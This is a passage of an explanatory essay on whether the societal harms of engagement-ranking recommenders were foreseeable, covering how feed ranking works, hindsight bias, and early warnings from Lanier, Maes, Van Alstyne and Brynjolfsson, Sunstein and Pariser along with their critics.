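# Were the societal harms of engagement-optimizing recommenders foreseeable, and who foresaw them?

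## How engagement ranking works and what counts as foreseeing its harms

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the suggested videos beside a YouTube clip, or the next video on TikTok. Unlike a search engine, it works without a query. Since about 2010 the largest social media firms have built their recommenders around engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Critics blame that practice for political polarization, the spread of false information, violence and harm to teenagers. Some of them warned early, a few before any such system existed.

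Whether those critics foresaw a given harm depends on whether they predicted it, whether it came about, and whether the ranking caused it. These are separate questions, though people often conflate them, and the last is the hardest to answer. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence on social media recommendation as mixed for adolescent well-being, polarization and news consumption.

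### From a pile of posts to an ordered feed

Facebook (2021) described how its News Feed ranked posts. The software first gathered every post that the user's friends, groups and pages had shared since the user's last login, plus older posts the user had never seen and posts that friends had since begun discussing actively. The average user had more than 1,000 of these a day. A lightweight model narrowed them to about 500. Larger neural networks then estimated the probability that the user would like each remaining post, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the products for each post and sorted the posts by total. Finally, it applied rules for variety so that the user did not get one video after another.

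The central step is a weighted sum:

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

V is the score of one post for one user at one moment, each p is the predicted chance of one kind of action, and each w is the weight of that action. Engagement ranking means ordering items by such a sum. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, judges that the big platforms' systems are far more alike than different. All of them estimate the probabilities from how similar users behaved toward similar posts. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years gives the platform a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

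The probabilities come from that data, but employees choose the weights, and their choice can decide what people see. Suppose a feed has room at the top for either a cousin's holiday photograph or a neighbour's angry post about the local school. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a like has weight 1 and a share has weight 2.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if a comment weighs 2 | Score if a comment weighs 5 |
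|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| School quarrel | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

If an engineer raises the comment weight from 2 to 5, perhaps hoping for more conversation, the quarrel moves above the photograph, with the order flipping at exactly 3.5. This happens because people comment more on arguments than on beach photographs. Neither post has changed, and nobody has written a rule favouring quarrels.

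Real weights can be far more lopsided. When Twitter published parts of its code in 2023, an accompanying file gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight, according to CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. These figures are easy to misread because the weights multiply the predicted chance of each action, not counts of past actions. After X, as Twitter is now called, published newer code, users concluded that one report of a post cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 blog post on that code, explains that this is a mistake because reports are so rare that their predicted chance is tiny, and the large negative weight only makes them big enough to affect the score.

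Two features of engagement ranking complicate any claim that it caused a harm. First, people adapt what they post to it. Narayanan cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention, and he attributes most of social media's troubles to software and human behaviour together. Second, the ranking predicts any one person's behaviour poorly. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Any power ranking has lies in its aggregate effect across millions of people and posts, which is hard to see in any one user's history.

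### Why firms that sell advertising chose engagement

A company that sells advertising gains when people return often and stay long. That goal is hard to use for ranking posts, because no one can trace a user's loyalty next year back to a single decision to put one post above another. Companies use engagement instead, Narayanan argues, because every post shown produces an immediate record of what the user did with it, and users who engage are more likely to come back and see more advertisements. The engineers who use engagement know that it is a proxy for long-term use.

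The commercial reasons for engagement ranking were public. Boulton (2009), in *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage*, wrote in the trade magazine eWeek that Facebook reorganized its home page in October 2009 to raise engagement, and with it the time people spent and the advertising they saw. Twitter's advertisers had complained that their tweets got lost in a chronological timeline, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines*.

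Facebook's own tests also favoured ranking. In 2013 the company reported that when it stopped ranking posts and showed them in chronological order, people read fewer stories and left fewer likes and comments (quoted in Blackman, *How does Facebook decide what to show you?*). But a system that ranks posts by their chances of getting likes and comments should be expected to collect more of them, and the test did not show whether people were better off. In 2018 a Facebook employee wrote in an internal presentation, which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published at Gizmodo, that colleagues often took the value of ranking as "an article of faith".

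Engagement and revenue are less closely linked than critics sometimes suppose. Stray and colleagues point out that even ad-funded services often use separate recommenders for content and advertisements, with different targets, and that in many settings better-optimized content does not directly increase revenue. Facebook also says that it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and sets its weights accordingly. Recommenders can also target stated opinions instead of behaviour. Netflix at first recommended the films that a user would probably rate highly on a scale of one to five. But anyone who rejects engagement has to choose something else for the software to maximize, and Stray and colleagues treat that choice as an open problem.

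### When the platforms adopted it

Recommenders are older than social media feeds. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Facebook's News Feed began in 2006, and descriptions of its first form differ. Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009) described the original feed as an algorithmic selection of friends' most interesting activity. In Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology*, Chris Cox, who worked on the feed, remembered a "very simple" stream. By March 2009 the default view was a stream of recent updates.

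The clearest date for Facebook's turn to engagement is 23 October 2009, when the company told software developers in *Simplifying the Stream* (2009) that the News Feed would now show popular content, chosen by an algorithm partly on the number of likes and comments. A separate Live Feed would carry recent posts. Facebook advised developers to make their stories "highly engaging" so that they would appear. Boulton quoted a Facebook engineer who said the algorithm also considered how likely the user was to interact with the story. A formula called EdgeRank, in use in 2010, combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age, using scores that engineers had set by hand. Machine learning replaced it, and by August 2013, when Facebook's Lars Backstrom explained the system to reporters, the software scored every post and chose about 300 a day from a median of 1,500, according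 to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. In 2018 Facebook changed the formula again to favour what it called meaningful social interactions.

YouTube already ranked by engagement before 2012, but that year it switched from favouring clicks to favouring watch time. In 2011 its engineers had applied machine learning to recommendations to maximize clicks. Views soared, according to Business Insider, but users hopped from video to video without finishing them. YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time in March 2012 and did the same for search in October, a change that Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) covered. Between the two changes, YouTube told video creators that the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, with sexualized preview pictures as the stock example, and that more watching would bring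 them more revenue. In a hypothetical case, one video has a 10% chance of a click, but the average viewer leaves within a minute. Another has a 4% chance, but its viewers stay for eight minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top. Ranking by expected watch time puts the second on top, with 0.32 minutes against at most 0.1 for the first.

Twitter adopted machine-learned ranking later, in 2016, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), a paper by its own researchers. It had begun with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In February 2016 the ranking was optional; Fortune (2016) reported that Twitter would switch it on for everyone within weeks and let users opt out. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016, used ranking from the start. Its main feed depends very little on whom a user follows,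 and ByteDance had been releasing products that work this way since 2012. The approach has since spread and become more automatic. The ranking code that X released in January 2026 replaces hand-built features with a single large neural network, according to PPC Land.

These dates affect who can claim foresight. A writer who described personalized media in 1995 was forecasting, while one who criticized Facebook's feed in 2011 was partly describing something that had existed for two years. The dates also matter for causation, because whatever went wrong on Twitter before 2016 happened on an almost purely chronological feed, where retweets carried posts to strangers without a ranking formula.

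### A test for foresight

Courts use "foreseeable" in a technical sense that bears on liability. In the plain sense, it concerns what people could have known, and did say, beforehand. A warning is stronger evidence of foresight if it was public, or at least on record, before the harm; if it described the mechanism; if it identified who would be hurt; if it included a time or a condition; and if it could have turned out wrong.

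A warning that comes true is better evidence of foresight if it was specific enough to fail. A critic in 2010 could have warned that social media would damage society. That could hardly turn out false, because every society suffers some damage in every decade and someone will always connect it with the newest medium. Another critic could have warned that if a video site ranked by watch time, then within five years teenagers who watched a dieting video there would get a run of more extreme ones, and would develop eating disorders more often than similar teenagers who used the site with recommendations switched off. This critic would have named a cause, a group of victims, a deadline and a comparison that might come out the other way, so if the prediction came true, it would be evidence that the critic understood something.

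The second warning is a conditional forecast, a prediction that something will happen if stated conditions hold. If the site stops ranking by watch time, the condition no longer holds, so the forecast has not failed. If we counted it as a failure, any warning that people heeded would look like a false alarm, a warning of harm that did not come or was far smaller than predicted.

A warning can meet some of the five requirements but not others. An internal memo that describes a harm exactly is good evidence of what the company knew, but if no outsider read it, it is poor evidence of what legislators could have known. A critic may also be right about a harm but wrong about its cause. For example, expecting citizens to grow apart because they would choose sources they agreed with is not the same as predicting the effects of software that chooses for them.

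### Hindsight bias and the missing false prophets

The reason for insisting on dated records is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened than before. In the classic demonstration, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which result had occurred, a different one for each group, so three of them were told something false. All five groups then estimated how probable each result had been, based on the passage.

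Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. A false outcome had a similar effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those told nothing. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They also viewed the evidence differently. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more important to students who thought the British had won than to those who thought they had lost.

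Two further experiments come closer to the task of judging today what Facebook's managers should have foreseen in 2012. In one, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it; their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who had not been told. In the other, students guessed what people who did not know the outcome had answered, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague collected people's predictions; months later, the same people remembered giving higher odds than they really had to the things they believed had happened. A critic's recollection in 2020 of having foreseen the harms in 2010 is therefore weak evidence, even if it is honest.

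Recent attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public replication catalogue, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found only a small effect even when they pooled all their comparisons. Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias's usual size is therefore in doubt, but relying on documents written at the time is still an easy way to guard against it, because later events don't change the text of a document from 2011.

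Dated documents do not solve a second problem, selection. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, observed of the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event, when one can see which disaster it pointed to. Before the event, the true signals are mixed with many others that point elsewhere. Predictions about social media are mixed in the same way. Suppose that in 2010 two hundred writers each predict one harm from social media, divided evenly among ten possible harms, and that by 2020 two of the ten have happened. Forty writers were right, but a writer who picked a harm at random would have had the same one-in-five chance. A collection of the forty correct essays would still look impressive, as would a collection by forty other writers if two other harms had happened.

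Only a higher success rate than that would show skill, and calculating the rate requires counting the other 160 writers as well as the successes. The assessment must also include people who looked at the same systems in the same years and expected no harm, or expected good, because their reasons show how much doubt an informed observer could reasonably have had at the time.

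## Warnings made before such systems existed, 1995 to 2001

In the mid-1990s many computer scientists expected people to cope with the flood of online information by using "agents", programs that would watch what a person read or bought, infer the person's interests and fetch more of the same. Their best-known advocate was Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab. In the 1995 book *Being Digital*, Negroponte called the personalized newspaper that an agent would compile the "Daily Me". In a Wired column that year (archived in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database), Negroponte described agents that would use a model of their owner to screen information and would anonymously tell sellers what the owner wanted.

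Almost no such agents were on sale when the first critics warned about them. Some who expected agents to do good replied to the critics, so the reasons on both sides are on record.

### Jaron Lanier and the argument over agents

In 1995 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". One of Lanier's practical objections was that an agent could hold only a "cartoon model" of a person's interests, so the person would see a cartoon version of the world. The agent would file someone curious about Balinese ritual under travel and offer them a travel game show. Lanier called the model self-reinforcing but did not explain how. Presumably, the agent learns from the person's reactions, but the person can react only to what the agent has selected, so the agent rarely gets evidence that its model is wrong.

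Another practical objection was that if people saw the world through their agents, advertisers would stop persuading people and learn to control the agents, "through bribing, hacking, whatever". In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece for Wired, Lanier predicted "counter-agent agencies" that would learn how agents worked and attract them as flowers attract bees. Ordinary people without that knowledge would become invisible.

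This part of the essay proved the most accurate. People who wanted an audience on Facebook or YouTube later shaped their material to suit the software, for example by using sexualized thumbnails on YouTube. But Lanier imagined an agent that worked for its user while advertisers attacked it from outside, whereas Facebook and YouTube both ran the recommender and sold the advertising.

Lanier thought these were lesser problems, "not the ones that make my blood boil", and an enthusiast could answer any of them by promising a better agent. The "monster problem" was that agents make people diminish themselves. In Lanier's account, people defer to a program because someone has told them it is smart. They begin to think of it as a person, then of themselves as something like the program, and finally limit themselves to the tastes and habits that its categories can represent. The agent seems to understand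 them because they have become simpler. Lanier compared this with people who already arranged their lives to suit the crude databases behind credit ratings.

On Lanier's argument, the harm therefore came more from the user's attitude than from the code. He did not object to a filter if users could see and correct its profile of them, and he held that such a program would no longer count as an agent.

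Lanier offered little evidence for the larger claim, only an invitation to watch owners of Apple's Newton, a handheld computer with some agent features, contort themselves to make it look clever. Lanier did not compare them with people who took notes on paper, and it is hard to think of an observation that would have disproved the claim. In the remark about advertising, Lanier was more specific, naming a mechanism and the people who would exploit it, but did not say when this would happen.

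Negroponte's reply is known mainly from Lanier's account, in which Negroponte called it "irresponsible" to present the argument in public "because it could mislead people". Lanier also reports that Negroponte and Pattie Maes, a Media Lab researcher, defended agents as a social equalizer that would give ordinary people the kind of help only the rich could afford. Maes also had a commercial interest as a founder of Firefly, which sold recommendation software. In 1995 she told Wired that agents would raise many interesting issues but that people would not be able to live without them, as the Elon/Pew Predictions Database records.

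Maes gave a fuller answer in the late 1990s, in an interview with John Brockman for the website Edge. Delegation always carries a risk that the job will be done differently, Maes said, and the word "agent" was there to remind people of it. Handing over a task also means losing the skill, as people who use pocket calculators have lost the knack of mental arithmetic. For checking the milk in the fridge, Maes did not mind. News was another matter:

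Maes warned that an agent that picks articles by what a reader liked before will offer "a narrower and narrower selection of news", until the reader sees one type of story. She called this "tunnel vision" and thought it could be dangerous. The remedy was a different design. Her group had built a personalized newspaper in two versions. In one, the reader saw only the articles the agent chose. In the other, the reader got the whole newspaper with the agent's choices highlighted, and could still come across something unexpected.

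Maes, who advocated agents and had a company in the business, described the narrowing loop more exactly than the critic had. She was also more hopeful about highlighting as a cure than events justified. Highlighting suits a newspaper, which a reader can leaf through in full, but it would have been little help in a feed with far more posts than anyone could look through.

Brockman, the interviewer, argued that a laboratory could build an agent that served its user, but a commercial agent would belong to a search engine or a bookseller. Maes answered that users would still own their personal data under a technical standard that Firefly and Netscape had proposed and Microsoft had joined. Brockman asked whether that was naive, and Maes said no. Brockman's view of ownership proved closer to what happened than Maes's or Lanier's, although the harms he expected were junk mail and the sale of medical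 profiles.

### Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model of a divided village

Lanier and Maes argued about what a program would do to its user. Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, asked what cheap communication would do to a whole population, even if everyone got exactly the contacts they wanted. They presented a first version of their paper in December 1996. The fuller version, *Electronic Communities* (1997), disputed the common belief that the internet was bound to produce a "global village".

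Their argument starts from the limits of a person's attention. The internet can put millions of people within reach, but nobody can deal with more than a few dozen a day. When distance no longer determines who those few dozen are, people may choose them by shared interest, profession or ethnic group. Neighbours with little in common, who used to meet because they lived near each other, may then stop meeting.

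To make this precise, the model gives every person a profile, which is a list of how much he or she knows, directly or through contacts, about each of T topics. The similarity of two people i and j is the cosine of the angle between their profiles:

S = (Pᵢ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pᵢ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖)

It equals 1 when two people have the same mix of knowledge and 0 when they have no topic in common. A second measure, the index of balkanized affiliation, concerns communities. Let M(t) be the number of people with access to topic t, and M(s,t) the number with access to both s and t. Then

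β = 1 − the average, over all pairs of different topics, of M(s,t)² / (M(s) × M(t))

The index is 0 if everybody belongs to every community and 1 if no two communities share a member.

Proposition 1 describes the global village, in which people can handle unlimited contacts and access to everyone would make all profiles the same (S = 1 for every pair, and β = 0). Proposition 2 assumes that people can keep up fewer contacts than there are topics and prefer people like themselves. Under those conditions, communities formed online are more balkanized than communities formed by geography.

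Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson illustrate this with twelve agents, four each of types A, B and C, who can each maintain two contacts. At first the agents can reach only their neighbours, so they live in four villages of three. Villages of ABC, ABC, AAB and BCC reproduce the published figures. Agents in an ABC village have the profile (1, 1, 1), and those in the AAB village have (2, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between those two profiles is 3/√15, or about .77. It is only .2 between AAB and BCC, and 1 within a village. The average similarity over all 66 pairs of agents is .77.

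Topic A reaches nine people, B reaches all twelve and C reaches nine. For each pair of topics, the index squares the number of people who have access to both and divides by the product of the two topics' audiences. Nine people have both A and B, which gives 81/108, or .75, and B and C give the same. Six have both A and C, which gives 36/81, or .44. The average is .65, and β is one minus that, or .35.

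When every agent can reach every other, each drops its neighbours and links up with two agents of its own type, the contacts it prefers. Agents of the same type now have identical profiles, and agents of different types share nothing. Only 18 of the 66 pairs are of the same type, so average similarity falls to .27. No community shares a member with another, so β rises to 1. The paper compares this outcome to Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker, who might each learn more about their own trade online and lose the ability to put together a balanced meal.

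The result does not require strong preferences either. In a second example, where everyone can reach everyone, β is .49 if agents do not care whom they meet, .84 if they reserve one of their two contacts for their own type, and 1 if they reserve both. Giving agents more contacts does not by itself lower β, because they may use the extra contacts to meet more people like themselves.

The mathematics also implies that a small overlap between people's profiles is weak evidence that preferences or software have driven them apart. For two people of different types who have no preference, the similarity of their expected profiles is (C² + 2C) / (C² + 2C + T), where C is the number of contacts each can keep up and T is the number of topics. With two contacts each, the similarity is 8/11, or .73, for three topics and .07 for a hundred. People in a large and varied society will therefore overlap very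 little even if nobody is avoiding anybody.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson made a conditional forecast. In their model, wider access to communication fragments a population if people's tastes are narrower than what their neighbourhoods offer, but mixes it if people want more variety than their neighbourhoods offer. They state this as a corollary and say that no single outcome is inevitable. The forecast cannot be judged right or wrong until someone finds out how narrow people's tastes are.

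They had little evidence on that point. They cited a finding that papers with co-authors in different states or countries rose from 4.6% of those in four leading economics journals in the 1960s to 27.6% in the 1990s. This is good evidence that distance had come to matter less, but it does not show that economists had come to talk about fewer things. Good measurements of the variety in people's online news came only about a decade after the model.

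The paper's discussion raises possibilities that its proofs do not cover. The authors suggest that people's tastes may narrow as they indulge them, so that a wine lover ends up caring only about fine burgundies, but they allow that people may also tire of a subject and branch out. They doubt that fragmentation is always bad, since specialists who find each other do better work, though they note that some discoveries came from chance meetings between two fields. They also suspect that people who hear only their own side will trust the other side less. The model does not test this last claim, because it measures fragmentation and has no variable for how people feel about those outside their group.

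### Sunstein's case against the "Daily Me"

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave a reason why separated groups might also grow more extreme. His book *Republic.com* (2001) warned against Negroponte's "Daily Me". His essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) argued that a democracy of very different people requires them to come across material they did not choose in advance and to have some experiences in common. Newspapers and television networks had met both needs, if imperfectly, much as a public street does, where someone walking to the shops may run into a protest. Readers who specify their news in advance avoid such unplanned encounters.

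The next step depends on group polarization, an effect psychologists had found in more than a dozen countries. People who discuss a question with others who lean the same way usually move further in that direction. Sunstein gives examples in *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from the book. After discussion, moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist, and white people inclined to racial prejudice became less willing to blame white racism for conditions in American cities.

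Psychologists had two explanations for why discussion can make like-minded people's opinions firmer, and Sunstein accepted both. The first is that the group knows more arguments for its own side than for the other. For example, six people who lean against gun control might each know two arguments against it that the others have never heard, while all six know the same single argument in favour. After talking, each would know twelve arguments against and still only one in favour, so each would have better grounds for a firmer opinion, even though nobody had lied or applied pressure. The second is that people want the group to think well of them. Someone who wants to be known as a firm opponent of gun control, and finds the others firmer, takes a stronger position to match them.

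In the classic studies, people talked to each other, but most people who visit a political website only read. Sunstein argued that exposure to other people's views is enough to produce the effect, so conservatives who read conservative sites would become more extreme without discussing anything. He added that a sense of shared identity would strengthen the effect.

Sunstein called the second danger a cybercascade. People who know little about a question sensibly rely on what others seem to believe. If Joan does not know whether abandoned waste dumps are dangerous, and Mary is afraid of them, Joan may become afraid too. Carl then sees two worried people, and Don sees three. By then, disagreeing takes some confidence, although everyone's fear may rest on Mary's guess. Sunstein's most serious example was Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, who came across websites denying that HIV causes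 AIDS and spread the doubt through public statements to people at serious risk.

It is easier to foresee that cascades will happen than to predict a particular one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Sunstein cites, gave the example of a hundred people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. The first person acts alone, the second follows, and soon all hundred have joined. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would act. An observer could not have told these two nearly identical crowds apart beforehand. Sunstein could therefore be right that false beliefs would spread faster online even if he could not say which ones would spread, or where.

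Sunstein was partly describing what already existed in 2001, such as hoax e-mails about imaginary viruses and sites that accused President Clinton of murder. He predicted that such things would do more damage as audiences separated. He acknowledged that the internet can also spread corrections, but a correction is useless to people who do not listen to whoever issues it.

In places Sunstein wrote that the harm would follow "by a kind of iron logic of social interactions". Elsewhere he acknowledged that circumstances can weaken or eliminate group polarization, that many people would seek out opposing views, and that the movements against slavery and for civil rights had also been extreme in their time and had benefited from discussion among like-minded people. The "iron logic" claim is better evidence of foresight than the qualified version because it could more easily have been proved wrong.

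Sunstein drew his proposals mostly from broadcasting regulation. He wanted broadcasters and websites to disclose what they did for public debate and to agree on voluntary codes of conduct. He also suggested that government might subsidize sites where people of different views could deliberate. Under his proposals, the most popular sites would link to serious discussion of public questions, and strongly partisan sites would link to their opponents. Of the sixty political sites he had looked at, only nine linked to the other side, while thirty-five linked to allies. He wanted voluntary action tried first, and legislation considered if it failed. He was not sure that any of this would be worth doing, and wrote that there might be a problem here with no useful cure.

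### The first critics

Several of Sunstein's readers soon replied that he had exaggerated the danger. One contributor to a debate in the Boston Review noted that Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45% of the internet audience in March 2001. All three offered a mix of news and services that few visitors would have picked in advance, much as a newspaper does. The contributor added that the typical user was online for only about ten hours a month, which left plenty of time to run into disagreement elsewhere. In the same debate, the sociologist Michael Schudson argued more broadly in *Shaking Hands* that Americans share schools, holidays, sports and illnesses, and do not live very much of their lives through the media.

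This was persuasive as an account of 2001, and it used figures where Sunstein had mostly used examples. It was weaker as a forecast because it assumed that people would keep spending twenty minutes a day online and keep entering through pages that looked much the same to everyone. The Boston Review contributor feared instead that small publications, such as African-American newspapers, might lose their readers when mainstream news arrived free on every home page, and so supported Sunstein's links.

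In *Whose Republic?*, the law professor Anupam Chander (2002) asked who had taken part in the shared experiences that mass media were said to provide. Prime-time television in the United States showed few Latinos and almost no Asian-American families, so for members of minorities the general media had been a "Daily Them". The internet let a gay teenager in a small town find others, and the teenager was in no danger of forgetting what the majority thought. Chander also used group polarization as a counterargument. If hearing one's own views repeated makes them stronger, then mass media that repeat the majority's views must entrench the majority in them. On this view, the problem was the number of people with no internet access at all.

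This objection calls into question the value of what would be lost if audiences split, not the prediction that they would. Measurements of news diets cannot establish that value. The objection does weaken any argument that treats the era of three television networks as the healthy state from which later media have departed.

Chander's other objection was technical and has held up less well. Filters of the time matched keywords and could not detect irony or a political slant. Amazon had recommended new titles on paedophilia to a friend of Chander's who had searched for books on children's sex education. Chander concluded that a computer could not screen for politics until the next revolution in artificial intelligence. Hunter (2002) went further in *Philippic.com*, calling perfect filtering "essentially, science fiction".

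But a method that needed no such understanding was already in use. Firefly's software had no information about the restaurants themselves, as Maes explained in the interview with Brockman. It found people who had liked the same places as the user and recommended what else they liked. The same method can sort articles by politics without analyzing their text, provided that conservatives and liberals tend to like different ones. The critics had judged the feasibility of filtering by a technique that did require understanding, but the big platforms later built their recommenders on the method Firefly used.

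Few people defended Sunstein's remedies. Powe (2003), in *Disease and Cure?*, observed that Sunstein had used social science to support his diagnosis but not his cure. Powe argued that people who avoid opposing views would presumably not click on a link to them, and that if a link were enough to save the republic, it could not be in much danger. He also noted that Sunstein, in the afterword to the paperback, had called the internet "a fantastic boon" and on balance good for democracy. Powe read what remained of the argument as a warning about a harm that had not yet occurred.

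### What the three warnings left out

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, and later Sunstein, mostly expected people to do the filtering themselves, though they knew of software that did it for them. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mention Firefly and note that others may filter on a person's behalf without that person's knowledge or consent. Sunstein mentions TiVo, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes, and by Hunter's account he found some of Amazon's recommendations uncannily good. But in both arguments, software matters chiefly because it gives people more of what they want. Lanier came closer to anticipating later recommenders, because he described a program that decides what its user sees and misjudges the user.

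Understandably, none of them described a system that a company trains to maximize attention, since Facebook and YouTube did not yet exist. But this affects what their forecasts can be evidence for. A conservative who dislikes liberal opinions will not see them if he chooses his own sources, but if software ranks posts by the chance of a reaction, he may see many of the liberal opinions most likely to provoke an angry reply. Evidence that people do meet opposing views online therefore counts against Sunstein's forecast but does not show that engagement ranking is harmless.

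The difference also affects the remedies. A legally required link on a partisan website would have been visible to everyone who opened the page. A ranked feed would rank the link by its predicted chance of a click, and if Powe was right that few people would click, the software would place it near the bottom.

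## The filter bubble warning of 2011

In 2011 Eli Pariser, a former director of the liberal campaign group MoveOn.org, argued in a talk and a book, *The Filter Bubble*, that software had taken over the filtering Sunstein had expected readers to do themselves. The book's title became the usual name for the narrowed view people get when software chooses what they see based on their past behaviour.

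### Pariser's argument

In his talk *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, Pariser recalled that conservatives he had deliberately followed on Facebook had vanished from his feed. Facebook had recorded that he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links and, without asking him, had stopped showing him the conservatives' links. In December 2009, Google had also begun to tailor search results for everyone, including people who were not logged in, using 57 signals such as their location, browser and earlier searches.

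Maes had described the same narrowing loop in the 1990s. In *How the net traps us all in our own little bubbles* (2011), an extract from the book, Pariser argued that the loop's new form differed from older media in several ways. Viewers of a golf channel share it with other people, but nobody else has the same filter bubble. Viewers of Fox News choose it knowing which way it leans, whereas Google's users had not chosen a slant and Google did not tell them who it thought they were. Pariser also expected the filters to become harder to avoid, because more relevant pages sell more advertising.

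He warned that supporters and opponents of stem-cell research might get opposite results from the same search. He also predicted that people would meet fewer others unlike themselves and so lose what the political scientist Robert Putnam calls "bridging" social capital, the trust that forms between people of different backgrounds. Important but unpleasant subjects, such as homelessness or the growing prison population, would reach fewer readers, because it is easy to press "Like" on a friend's marathon and hard to press it on a report of killings in Darfur. Nieman Reports' *Links that Bind Us* quotes the book's warning that citizens were getting "parallel but separate universes" instead of shared facts.

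These predictions were more specific than most warnings because Pariser named the companies, the mechanism and the people affected. But he did not say how different the information people saw would become, or by when.

Pariser's requests were modest, and none were directed at legislators. He told the TED audience that newspapers had worried little about their civic duties in 1915, but had developed a code of ethics once people saw how much democracy depended on them. He asked the engineers of Facebook and Google, some of whom were in the room, to do the same. He wanted their software to show people things that were important, uncomfortable or challenging as well as relevant. He also wanted users to be able to understand the software's rules and have some control over what got through.

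### Reviewers try the searches

Pariser's evidence about Google was thin. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, he asked two friends to search for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other got information for investors. In early 2011 he repeated the exercise with "Egypt", and one friend's first page of results did not mention the protests there.

The two women who searched for "BP" were both educated, white, left-leaning and from the north-eastern United States. Pariser reasoned that if their results differed so much, those of an elderly Texan Republican would differ even more. But since the women had similar politics, something else probably caused the difference in their results, and it may have been something that would not lead to different results for left and right.

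Some reviewers ran their own searches. Slate's reviewer asked five people, from a Republican on Wall Street to a self-described "quasi-socialist", to search for two congressmen, a Republican budget plan and "Obamacare". Their results were nearly the same. An insurance consultant in Iowa saw Wikipedia's pages on the congressmen above their official sites, while the others saw the official sites first, but no difference matched anyone's politics. Google told the reviewer that it had algorithms to limit personalization. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, said the effects of personalization had been light in his experience. Paul Boutin, who reviewed the book for The Wall Street Journal, also got almost identical results from a handful of people around the country, according to The Week. He still called the threat "real but not yet pandemic".

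The tests, with five volunteers and four searches, were enough to show that Pariser's two friends were not typical, but not that Google never sorted people by politics. The burden of proof was on Pariser, because he was claiming a general effect. The tests did not cover Facebook's feed, which was the source of his story about the missing conservatives. Slate's reviewer remarked that someone worried about personalization ought to pay more attention to Facebook.

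The same reviewer doubted that software would ever replace human editors in choosing news, because it would have to predict people's interest in events that had not happened yet. This was a poor forecast, because Facebook's software could learn from how other users reacted to a story in its first minutes, without needing to understand the event.

Other critics questioned how much harm a bubble could do. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Bubble Trouble* (2011), thought that democracies could withstand information bubbles better than Pariser believed. A reviewer for *Reason* found it bizarre to treat such filters as an invention of the internet, which had opened perhaps more channels between cultures than any other medium.

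### How much of the other side people saw

Testing the claim properly requires a measure of how far conservatives and liberals get their news from different sources. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, borrowed one from research on racial segregation. For 119 large American news and opinion sites, they calculated the share of daily visitors who called themselves conservative, excluding moderates. A person's "conservative exposure" is the average of those shares across the sites they visit. The isolation index is the average exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals. It would be 100 percentage points if the two groups had no sites in common, and zero if everyone used the same one.

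In 2009 the averages were 60.6% for conservatives and 53.1% for liberals, so the index for online news was 7.5. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the same index for other media and for the people Americans knew:

| Source of news or contact | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| People at work | 16.8 |
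| Neighbours | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
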